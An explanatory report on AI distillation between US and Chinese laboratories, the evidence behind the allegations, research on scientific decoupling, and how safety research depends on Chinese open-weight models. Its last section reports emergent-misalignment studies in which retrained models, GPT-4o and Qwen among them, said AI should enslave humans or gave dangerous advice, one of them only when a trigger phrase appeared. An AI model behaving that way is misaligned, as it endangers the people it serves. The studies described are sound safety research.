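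Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek used a version of the method to merge its specialist models into V4.

### Learning from text alone

Classic distillation needs the teacher model's probabilities for every possible token at each position, which a closed service does not provide. A customer sees only the text, which contains the one token chosen at each position. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on such text, but most people use it for both methods.

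A student with only the teacher's text can still learn by making that text more probable. If the teacher picks the first token in the example, the student's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Over many picks, the loss averages about 0.887, which is the divergence of 0.085 plus 0.802, an amount that depends only on the teacher. Reducing the loss therefore reduces the divergence, as training on the full list of probabilities would, but each answer provides much less information. The teacher picks the third token only once in ten tries on average, while the full list gives the student that token's probability at once.

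The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to choose and check each step. The student would learn very little from the final answer to a maths problem, such as "204", without the two pages of working that led to it.

A laboratory can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers against a list of criteria, with the scores serving as rewards in reinforcement learning. This is useful for tasks such as legal advice, where no program can check the result. Because the laboratory's model is not copying the grader's text, it could in principle become better than the grader at the task, but it may also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

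### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. It repeated the accusation in a memo to the House select committee on China in February 2026. OpenAI did not say in either case how many exchanges were involved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three laboratories of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven laboratories.

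| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
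| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and used the transcripts to help train three generations of Qwen. DeepSeek reportedly used Claude as a grader and to write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer users away from censored topics. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

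The US government has made broader claims. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It names six companies, calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development, and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

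### The replies and the evidence

China's foreign ministry rejects the accusations. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that in July China insisted its AI sector had progressed independently. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that on 9 September the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited this progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States not to smear China.

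DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text, as most models are. Because of such pages, it proves little when a Chinese model calls itself ChatGPT, as V3 sometimes did.

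Others object to the accusers' standards. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own copyright settlement with authors. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. However, opening accounts with stolen payment details is a crime regardless of how the buyer uses the answers.

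Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. It matched technical data about the accounts to particular laboratories and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies saw some of the same activity on their own services. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. It also competes with the companies it accuses, supports export controls, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

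The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the laboratories learned. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal software. Some of this is ordinary use of a coding assistant by a company that was not allowed to use Claude.

The government's advisory contains a clear error. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. Some of the listed models could have contributed to later updates of R1 and V3, but not to the versions that made DeepSeek famous.

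The claim about Kimi K3 also needs more support than the government has given. Fable 5 was less than two months old when Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training. In its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot using mainly Claude Opus, and the only attempt to use Fable it describes is one that Z.ai abandoned. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence.

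There is better evidence that the practice itself is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from Chinese organisations, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. This finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's records.

### China's own inquiry

Anthropic's September report also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests. These contained passwords belonging to major Chinese companies and surveillance-camera records uploaded by a user probably linked to the Chinese military. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests from engineers who were building a police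 database.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then opened an inquiry. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported it, citing people with knowledge of the matter. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that it had questioned staff at both. By 22 September it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

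The inquiry concerns data leaving China, not whether Chinese companies copied an American model. Sputnik reports that officials feared military, police and business data had been exposed to the United States, in breach of Chinese data-security rules. This would explain why Alibaba, accused of by far the largest campaign, was not a focus. The inquiry does not confirm Anthropic's account, but it suggests that the regulator found it plausible enough to check. Two weeks earlier, the foreign ministry had dismissed American accusations as smears.

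### How much distillation explains

DeepSeek's own experiments give the clearest public evidence of what distillation can do. In January 2025 it trained several smaller models, including four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. It used only the text, as an outsider would have to, although the text included R1's full reasoning. Epoch AI compares the results, in per cent:

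| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. This version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6 per cent. Copying a stronger model therefore worked far better than having a small model discover good reasoning by itself. Yet no distilled model matched R1 on any of the three tests, and the smallest fell far short. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement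 learning.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold. The reduction varies by subject. It was several-fold for the science questions in GPQA and more than a hundredfold for MATH, so a single test can mislead. Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy.

The accusations involve enough text to matter. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens of text, and that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion from its alleged 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges from February are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, but the 12.1 million alleged in September are much more serious.

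Copying answers has limits as a way to catch up. The copier has to wait for a model's release, collect its answers and then train on them, while the leader works on the next model. The leader can also keep its best model private; Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the areas their training covered. Epoch AI points out that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a laboratory still has to build and run training environments itself.

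Distillation cannot explain the architectural work of Chinese laboratories either. Claude's answers contain nothing about how to compress a KV cache or keep a trillion-parameter training run stable. But a laboratory can use the computing power it saves by copying for its own experiments, and a student model can surpass its teacher if it also learns from answers that a program has checked. Distillation could therefore help a laboratory that is behind prepare to take the lead, although copying alone would not put it ahead.

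According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If so, Z.ai had been relying significantly on American models. However, the claim rests on one anonymous person, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

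On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories considerable time and computing in post-training, especially for coding and agent tasks, but calling it the core of their work overstates its role.

### Countermeasures and what they cost researchers

American companies try to make their models' answers less useful for training. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since o1, and Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new programming accounts from changing the messages or instructions that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. It runs classifiers that look for signs of distillation and block suspicious requests. It can also require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. These checks add to the regional bans that already exclude researchers in China.

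The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would make the stolen data less reliable without alerting the thief.

Each of these measures also obstructs legitimate research. Scientists who study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer need the reasoning itself, because a summary may leave out the step that matters. Anthropic's new restriction makes it harder to run a standard experiment in which researchers change one earlier message and see how the reasoning changes. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education and security research because fraudsters often used these accounts, so a student without an institution to vouch for her may wait longer or give up.

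Secretly altered answers would do the most damage. Anthropic says the typical signs of distillation are large numbers of similar prompts aimed at a narrow ability. A researcher testing a model on thousands of similar questions produces much the same pattern. If the company mistook her for a distiller and blocked her, she would at least know, but if it altered the answers, she could publish false results without realising it.

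Academic researchers also use distillation. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and it became competitive with o1-preview on mathematics. For a later version they used reasoning from R1, whose licence allows distillation. Hiding the reasoning of American models gives other researchers a reason to use R1's too, which would make Western research more reliant on Chinese models.

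The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act raises similar problems. It would create a public list of those who carry out "model extraction" attacks and expose them to sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection. Critics cited by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 say it relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which companies can rewrite at any time. They want the law to apply only to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to make the government publish a summary of its evidence, and to protect open-source development and safety research. Without such limits, a law aimed at companies such as Alibaba could also apply to a professor who trained a small model on Claude's answers.

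*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the bill and calls for putting the laboratories on the Entity List, arguing that this would give American developers more time to make their models safe. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower bipartisan bill from October that would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation.

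Checking identities and acting against fraud are easier to justify than hiding a model's reasoning or altering its answers, because they still let verified researchers get accurate results. Companies could reduce the remaining harm by giving vetted researchers fuller access, including to the reasoning. Researchers in China would still be excluded, even those with no connection to the accused laboratories.

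## What separation does to the pace of progress

Separation slows progress when it cuts researchers off from ideas they would have used. Economists who studied earlier breaks between scientific communities found that the researchers who relied most on foreign work or foreign partners often produced less afterwards. None of these studies covers the companies that build large language models. Anyone can read a published AI method on the day it appears, so the loss in AI is probably smaller than in the worst historical cases, but it depends heavily on how much the leading laboratories publish.

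### A model with invented numbers

A small model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what the loss depends on. Suppose the leading bloc has 100 useful ideas a year and the following bloc has 60, and that 30 ideas are common to both. The leader then has 70 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower has 30 that the leader lacks. If each bloc takes up 80 per cent of what it lacks, the totals are

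leader: 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124
follower: 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 116.

If all exchange stops, the blocs have only their own 100 and 60 ideas. The leader loses 19 per cent of its total and the follower 48 per cent. Other assumptions give different results:

| Case | Ideas in common | Take-up | Leader's total | Follower's total | Leader's loss if exchange stops | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
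| Starting case | 30 | 80% | 124 | 116 | 19% | 48% |
| No overlap | 0 | 80% | 148 | 140 | 32% | 57% |
| Large overlap | 50 | 80% | 108 | 100 | 7% | 40% |
| Low take-up | 30 | 40% | 112 | 88 | 11% | 32% |
| Secretive leader | 30 | Leader takes up 80%, follower 30% | 124 | 81 | 19% | 26% |

A large overlap reduces both blocs' losses, because there is less to exchange. The take-up determines how far apart the blocs end up. If their own ideas number a and b and both take up a share s of what they lack, the difference between their totals is

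(a − b)(1 − s),

whatever the overlap. At 80 per cent take-up the leader is 8 ideas ahead, and after full separation it is 40 ahead.

The secretive leader roughly resembles the American companies today, which publish little about their best models while Chinese laboratories publish a lot. In that case, the leader loses 24 ideas under full separation and the follower loses 21, although the follower still loses a larger share of its total.

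Separation has so far been partial, since the two communities still share papers and model weights. If limits on visits and joint projects cut take-up from 80 to 60 per cent, the totals fall only to 118 and 102.

The model covers one year and treats all ideas as equally valuable. A lost idea might have led to others, which would make the true loss larger, but a bloc can also discover a missing idea itself later. Many AI methods are also worth more to a bloc with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture-of-experts makes a training run of 10²⁰ calculations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ calculations 4 times as efficient.

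The most useful ideas may also be ones that nobody shares. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Leading laboratories in both countries keep their training data secret, so papers on architecture may cover the smaller source of progress. But the largest of these experiments used about 330,000 times less computation than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, and runs this small would undervalue any design that helps mainly at large scale.

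### The collapse of international science after 1914

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the date stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Germany sent 70 mathematicians to the international congress of 1912, but the organisers invited none in 1920 or 1924.

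The share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of work from home. Citations of prewar foreign work did not fall in the same way, so scientists had probably lost track of new research abroad and were not just refusing to credit their enemies.

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing the output of fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with that of fields that had relied on leading research from home. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations of leading research went to the other camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 a field like American biochemistry published 33 per cent fewer papers a year than it would have if its output had followed the same trend as a field like American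 biology. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on the other camp, the estimated loss was 55 per cent. The affected fields had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

Access to the best work mattered most. Output fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The drop in papers was also far larger among scientists who had been more productive than average.

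War disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested several alternative explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons research, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. Scientists who relied on foreign work were also no more likely to die than other scientists. However, the figures compare fields and do not measure how much science as a whole lost.

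Published AI research faces no comparable delay, because papers go online for everyone at once. A 500-day wait would be longer than any 2026 estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. The closest modern equivalent of the missing journals is the secrecy of the leading companies, which withhold their top results, the kind that mattered most in 1914. But companies can hire a rival's staff, test its product or train models on its answers, options that the university scientists of 1914 mostly lacked.

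### US-China tensions since 2016

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to science and engineering after relations between the United States and China began to worsen in 2016. They used online CVs and a large database of papers, inferred from names which researchers were ethnically Chinese, and followed both those researchers and others up to 2019.

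| Group | Compared with | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students starting doctorates | Other doctoral students (129,223 students in all) | 15% less likely to enrol in the US |
| Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities | Other graduates (50,890 in all) | 4% less likely to take a first job in the US |
| Citations of American papers by teams in China | Their citations of British papers (2.1 million citing papers) | Share of references down about 6.5% |
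| Citations of Chinese papers by teams in the US | Citations of Chinese papers by British teams (2.8 million citing papers) | No significant change |
| Researchers in China who relied on American work | Researchers in China who relied on British work (11,977 in all) | No significant change in output |
| Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Other researchers in the US (273,316 in all) | 8% fewer papers; 10% higher rate of giving up publishing |

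The measurable loss of output was therefore in the United States, and it also affected ethnically Chinese researchers with no professional ties to China. Many of the changes began before the China Initiative and the visa limits of 2018, so Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to fear and a sense of hostility. Doctoral enrolment fell more steeply in Republican-leaning states and among students from top universities, who had the best alternatives.

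Citations fell most sharply for the highest-impact recent work, as they had after 1914. Yet the Chinese researchers who had relied on American science published about as much as before. They could still read American papers, while scientists in 1917 often could not get German ones. The data may also end too early to show a slow decline.

The Quincy Institute warns that broad American barriers would drive top researchers to Beijing. Flynn and colleagues found little sign of this among doctoral students up to 2019. Those who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, and enrolment in Chinese universities did not rise. Britain, Canada and Australia may therefore have gained some of the students the United States lost.

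These findings are relevant to AI because American AI research relies heavily on people who took their first degree in China. But paper counts are a poor measure of research at companies that publish little, and company staff may react differently. Flynn and colleagues cite Sim and Hong (2025), who found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies put more effort into their jobs as tensions rose.

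### What lost partners cost

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, studied how the China Initiative and other American measures of 2018 affected scientists in China. They compared 23,662 researchers who had often written papers with Americans with 17,858 who had often written with Europeans, from 2013 to 2021. After 2018, citations of the first group's work fell by 6 per cent relative to the second group's, and its papers in top journals fell by about 9 per cent. Its total number of papers fell only slightly.

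These researchers replaced their lost American co-authors with people from China or other countries, but the replacements were less accomplished on average. The most productive researchers suffered most, as did those in fields that Americans dominated and those whose American partners had led the joint work.

Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss in China because they studied researchers who had cited American papers, while those in *Scientific Isolation?* had written papers with Americans. Losing a coauthor seems to do more harm than losing touch with part of a foreign literature. The estimate is uncertain because a study by Li and Wang (2024), which Aghion and colleagues mention, used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect.

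By their rough estimate for China as a whole, without the decline in joint papers, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, but their total output would have been only about 4 per cent higher. The estimate includes the entire decline in joint work after 2018, including whatever part the pandemic caused. China's output in top journals kept rising despite the decline.

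Separation also hurt researchers in the United States who had Chinese partners. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Researchers who had worked with people in China then became less productive than those who had worked with people in other countries. Aghion and colleagues say the loss per affected researcher was about as large as the loss they found in China. The total loss was probably greater in China, where 146,000 researchers had American partners in 2018, compared with 99,000 researchers in the United States who had Chinese partners.

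These results apply best to university AI research, where joint papers are still fairly common. They are of little use for understanding DeepSeek or OpenAI, because the two companies do not write papers with each other. Measures based on top journals also fit AI poorly, because the field publishes much of its best work at conferences.

### Joint AI papers and who cites Chinese science

For *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues analysed about 5 million papers and more than 350,000 scientists. Using matched comparisons, they found that AI papers with researchers from both China and the US had more impact than papers with researchers from only one of the two.

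This does not prove that collaboration improved the papers. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and matching can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. Coauthors in two countries also have colleagues and former students in both who are likely to cite their paper. If governments banned all joint papers, many of the same researchers would still write good papers at home, so the loss would be smaller than the difference in impact.

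Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) studied leading chemists and found that American researchers cited Chinese articles 28 per cent less than comparable articles from other countries, after allowing for quality. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across the sciences. Chinese researchers cite American work far more than American researchers cite Chinese work, and American researchers show almost no preference for citing Chinese work.

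If American AI developers behaved like the chemists, separation would harm the United States less, because it would lose ideas that it was already neglecting. There is some evidence for this, as Fang and colleagues found that American inventors cite Chinese patents less in core AI than in areas outside it. But engineers can test a published AI method in days, so they do not have to trust its inventor's reputation. The spread of GRPO and the use of Kimi in an American coding tool suggest that language-model developers readily use Chinese work when it performs well.

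### The arguments about pace

Opponents of separation often say it wastes effort because each side has to rediscover what the other already knows. In the model, 30 of the blocs' 160 pieces of work are duplicates. The best-known case of duplication in AI is DeepSeek's work to match OpenAI's o1. It resulted from OpenAI's secrecy, and it had some value because DeepSeek published its method.

None of the studies measures the total waste. Iaria and colleagues found that after the break in 1914, the titles of papers became less similar to those from the other camp, by almost half a standard deviation. If duplication had been the main effect of the break, papers from the two camps should have stayed as similar as before or become more so.

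That result gives some support to the opposite argument, that separated communities try more varied approaches. But the scientists who lost access to the best foreign work also produced less. They wrote fewer papers that introduced new scientific terms and did less research worthy of a Nobel nomination. Any benefit from variety was evidently too small to make up for the loss.

In the model, more varied ideas help only if they are shared. Suppose that working apart cuts the number of ideas the two sides have in common from 30 to 10. If nothing crosses the border, their totals are still 100 and 60. If they share their results with 80 per cent take-up, the totals rise to 140 and 132, higher than in the starting case. The best arrangement for progress may therefore be to work independently and publish openly, as DeepSeek did with its workarounds for the slow links between its chips.

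Supporters of American restrictions argue that separation slows the follower more than the leader, and in the model the follower always loses the larger share of its total. The evidence is less one-sided, because the United States employs Chinese researchers as well as using Chinese ideas. A Chinese student who avoids the United States is a loss to American laboratories even if she goes to Canada, and the productivity losses that Flynn and colleagues found were all on the American side. *Scientific Isolation?*, however, found losses for China, which were largest in fields where the United States was strongest.

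The effect also varies by field. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) used patents from around the world and found that tensions had no significant overall effect on the flow of knowledge between the two countries, but had strong negative effects in some fields. These were mostly fields that relied on basic science, where the United States was strong and China was close behind. AI seems to fit that description, but the finding is only a hint about AI because patents miss most of what language-model developers learn from each other.

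Others argue that restrictions lose their force because they push China to become self-sufficient. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched scientific phrases in Chinese patents with earlier papers to estimate which countries' science the patents built on, from 2000 to 2025. It found that the patents had come to rely less on imported science, and concluded that limits on exporting knowledge are losing their effect. A patent can share a term with a paper without building on it, but this method covers more patents than citation data, which are sparse.

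It is harder to show that the restrictions caused this change. China's dependence on American technology, as measured by the patent citations Han and colleagues studied, began to fall around 2009, long before the chip controls or the China Initiative. A larger research budget and more trained scientists would have reduced that dependence anyway. Restrictions probably sped up the change in particular areas, such as software for Huawei's chips, while also leaving China with slower hardware.

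Finally, separation might speed up both sides by making them compete harder. Competition does affect what companies do, and DeepSeek's success helped push OpenAI to publish weights. But DeepSeek's openness made it a visible rival, and two companies can compete fiercely while reading each other's papers. Rivalry was intense during the First World War, yet scientists who lost access to foreign research published less. Some of them may have been doing secret military work instead, although the result did not depend on including chemists. No study separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of lost contact, so this argument remains largely untested.

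### When laboratories keep their methods secret

The leading American companies now keep their methods secret, so conference visits matter less, and ending official contact would cut off less written knowledge than it would have in 2019. But secrecy also makes personal contact more valuable, because a method that nobody has written down can spread only through people who know it. Aghion and colleagues found that losing American co-authors reduced Chinese researchers' output in top journals four times as much as the Americans' share of the authorship would suggest, so good partners evidently contribute things that are hard to replace. Engineers who change employers may bring even more, though contracts limit what they can pass on and Chinese rules restrict their travel.

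Companies sometimes disclose more when a rival does. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. The figures show how fast the companies are improving but not how they do it.

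OpenAI's figures also show how quickly one secretive company can progress. OpenAI tested its models on its own code and measured their log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post from the American testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself went from falling 2 per cent a year to falling 14 per cent.

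This acceleration came at OpenAI, which blocks users in China, after years of declining contact between American and Chinese researchers. Rapid progress therefore does not require close contact across the Pacific. But OpenAI can still read every published Chinese paper and employs people who trained in China, so the figures do not show how fast it would progress after a full separation. They also cover only pretraining, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

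The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. This fits Mowshowitz's account of the figures, in which OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the acceleration is only weak evidence that AI has replaced human researchers and their contacts.

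Ideas can also spread slowly within one country. In a November 2026 forum comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount only in late 2025. One possible reason is that the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, took longer to produce gains at Anthropic. DeepSeek had matched o1 on a mathematics competition by January 2025. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had its own reasoning model by early 2025 and the data are sparse, but it suggests that a company's skill and computing power can matter more than where it is based.

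AI systems that do research could change the value of each channel. An AI agent can read a foreign paper, write the code and test the method without meeting anyone, which should increase the use of published ideas. Unpublished ideas would increasingly come from companies with the best models and the most chips. In another invented example, automation raises the leader's own ideas from 100 to 300 a year, and everything else stays the same as in the case of the secretive leader. The leader's total becomes 324, and losing the follower's 24 ideas would cut it by only 7 per cent. The follower's total rises from 81 to 141, and full separation would cut it by 57 per cent.

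The result would be different if Chinese laboratories automated their research equally fast, and they may come close if open-weight models stay only months behind. Otherwise, Chinese researchers would gain more from using the strongest American models as research assistants than from attending conferences with the people who built them.

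## How safety research depends on contact across borders

Safety researchers look for harmful behaviour in AI systems and ways to prevent it. Western researchers do much of this work on Chinese models, and Chinese researchers build on Western methods and tests. Published methods would probably keep circulating after a political break, but the break would do more damage to testing and to each side's knowledge of how the other's models fail.

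### Chinese models as research material

Some safety experiments require a model's weights. Researchers may want to retrain the model, trace which internal signals lead to an answer, or alter those signals and see what changes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that programming interfaces do not give the access some of this research needs, and that open weights let testers attack a model with the same tools a real attacker could use. Tse heads Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Three of the co-authors work at Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open weights.

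Safety researchers often use Alibaba's Qwen models because they perform well for their size and the smaller ones run on a university's chips. *Emergent Misalignment*, a well-known paper published by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, used a Qwen model alongside an American one to test what a model learns from a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers retrained the American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them, then asked it about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

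The team trained other versions for comparison. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same faulty code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. Another version misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

Of the open models that Betley and colleagues tried, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o, though it gave misaligned answers much less often. This showed that the effect was not limited to OpenAI's model. Other researchers could also examine Qwen's weights, which they could not do with GPT-4o because OpenAI let customers retrain it only through its service.

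In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues retrained Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. In one retrained model they found a pattern of internal activity linked to the bad behaviour. Removing this pattern also made models trained on the other kinds of advice behave much better. That month, OpenAI's researchers found similar patterns inside GPT-4o, which nobody outside the company could have studied this way.

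*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for a common cause in three retrained models, one each for medicine, finance and sport. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside those subjects, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The study also measured how much retraining had raised the probability of a fixed bad answer relative to a good one. This relative probability rose for nine of ten new pairs of answers in every model, and the average rise was almost the same across models, although all the bad answers came from the medical model. The result is consistent with a common mechanism, but ten pairs are too few to prove one.

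Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory later added an emergent-misalignment experiment to the February 2026 edition of their risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They were following up on work by a Western team that had used a Chinese model, and neither group needed the other's permission.

### The danger of relying on Qwen

Qwen's gains from random rewards show what can go wrong when a whole field works on one family of models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested other reward rules while keeping the rest of the GRPO training the same. Before this training, their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

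| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 training steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; each answer had a 50 per cent chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The other false rewards rarely helped Olmo or Llama models either. Shao and colleagues also tried two training methods recently published by other researchers, one of which uses a single worked problem. Both succeeded on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

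Part of the explanation is that Qwen often solves problems by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. But this shift cannot account for the whole gain. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9 per cent, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

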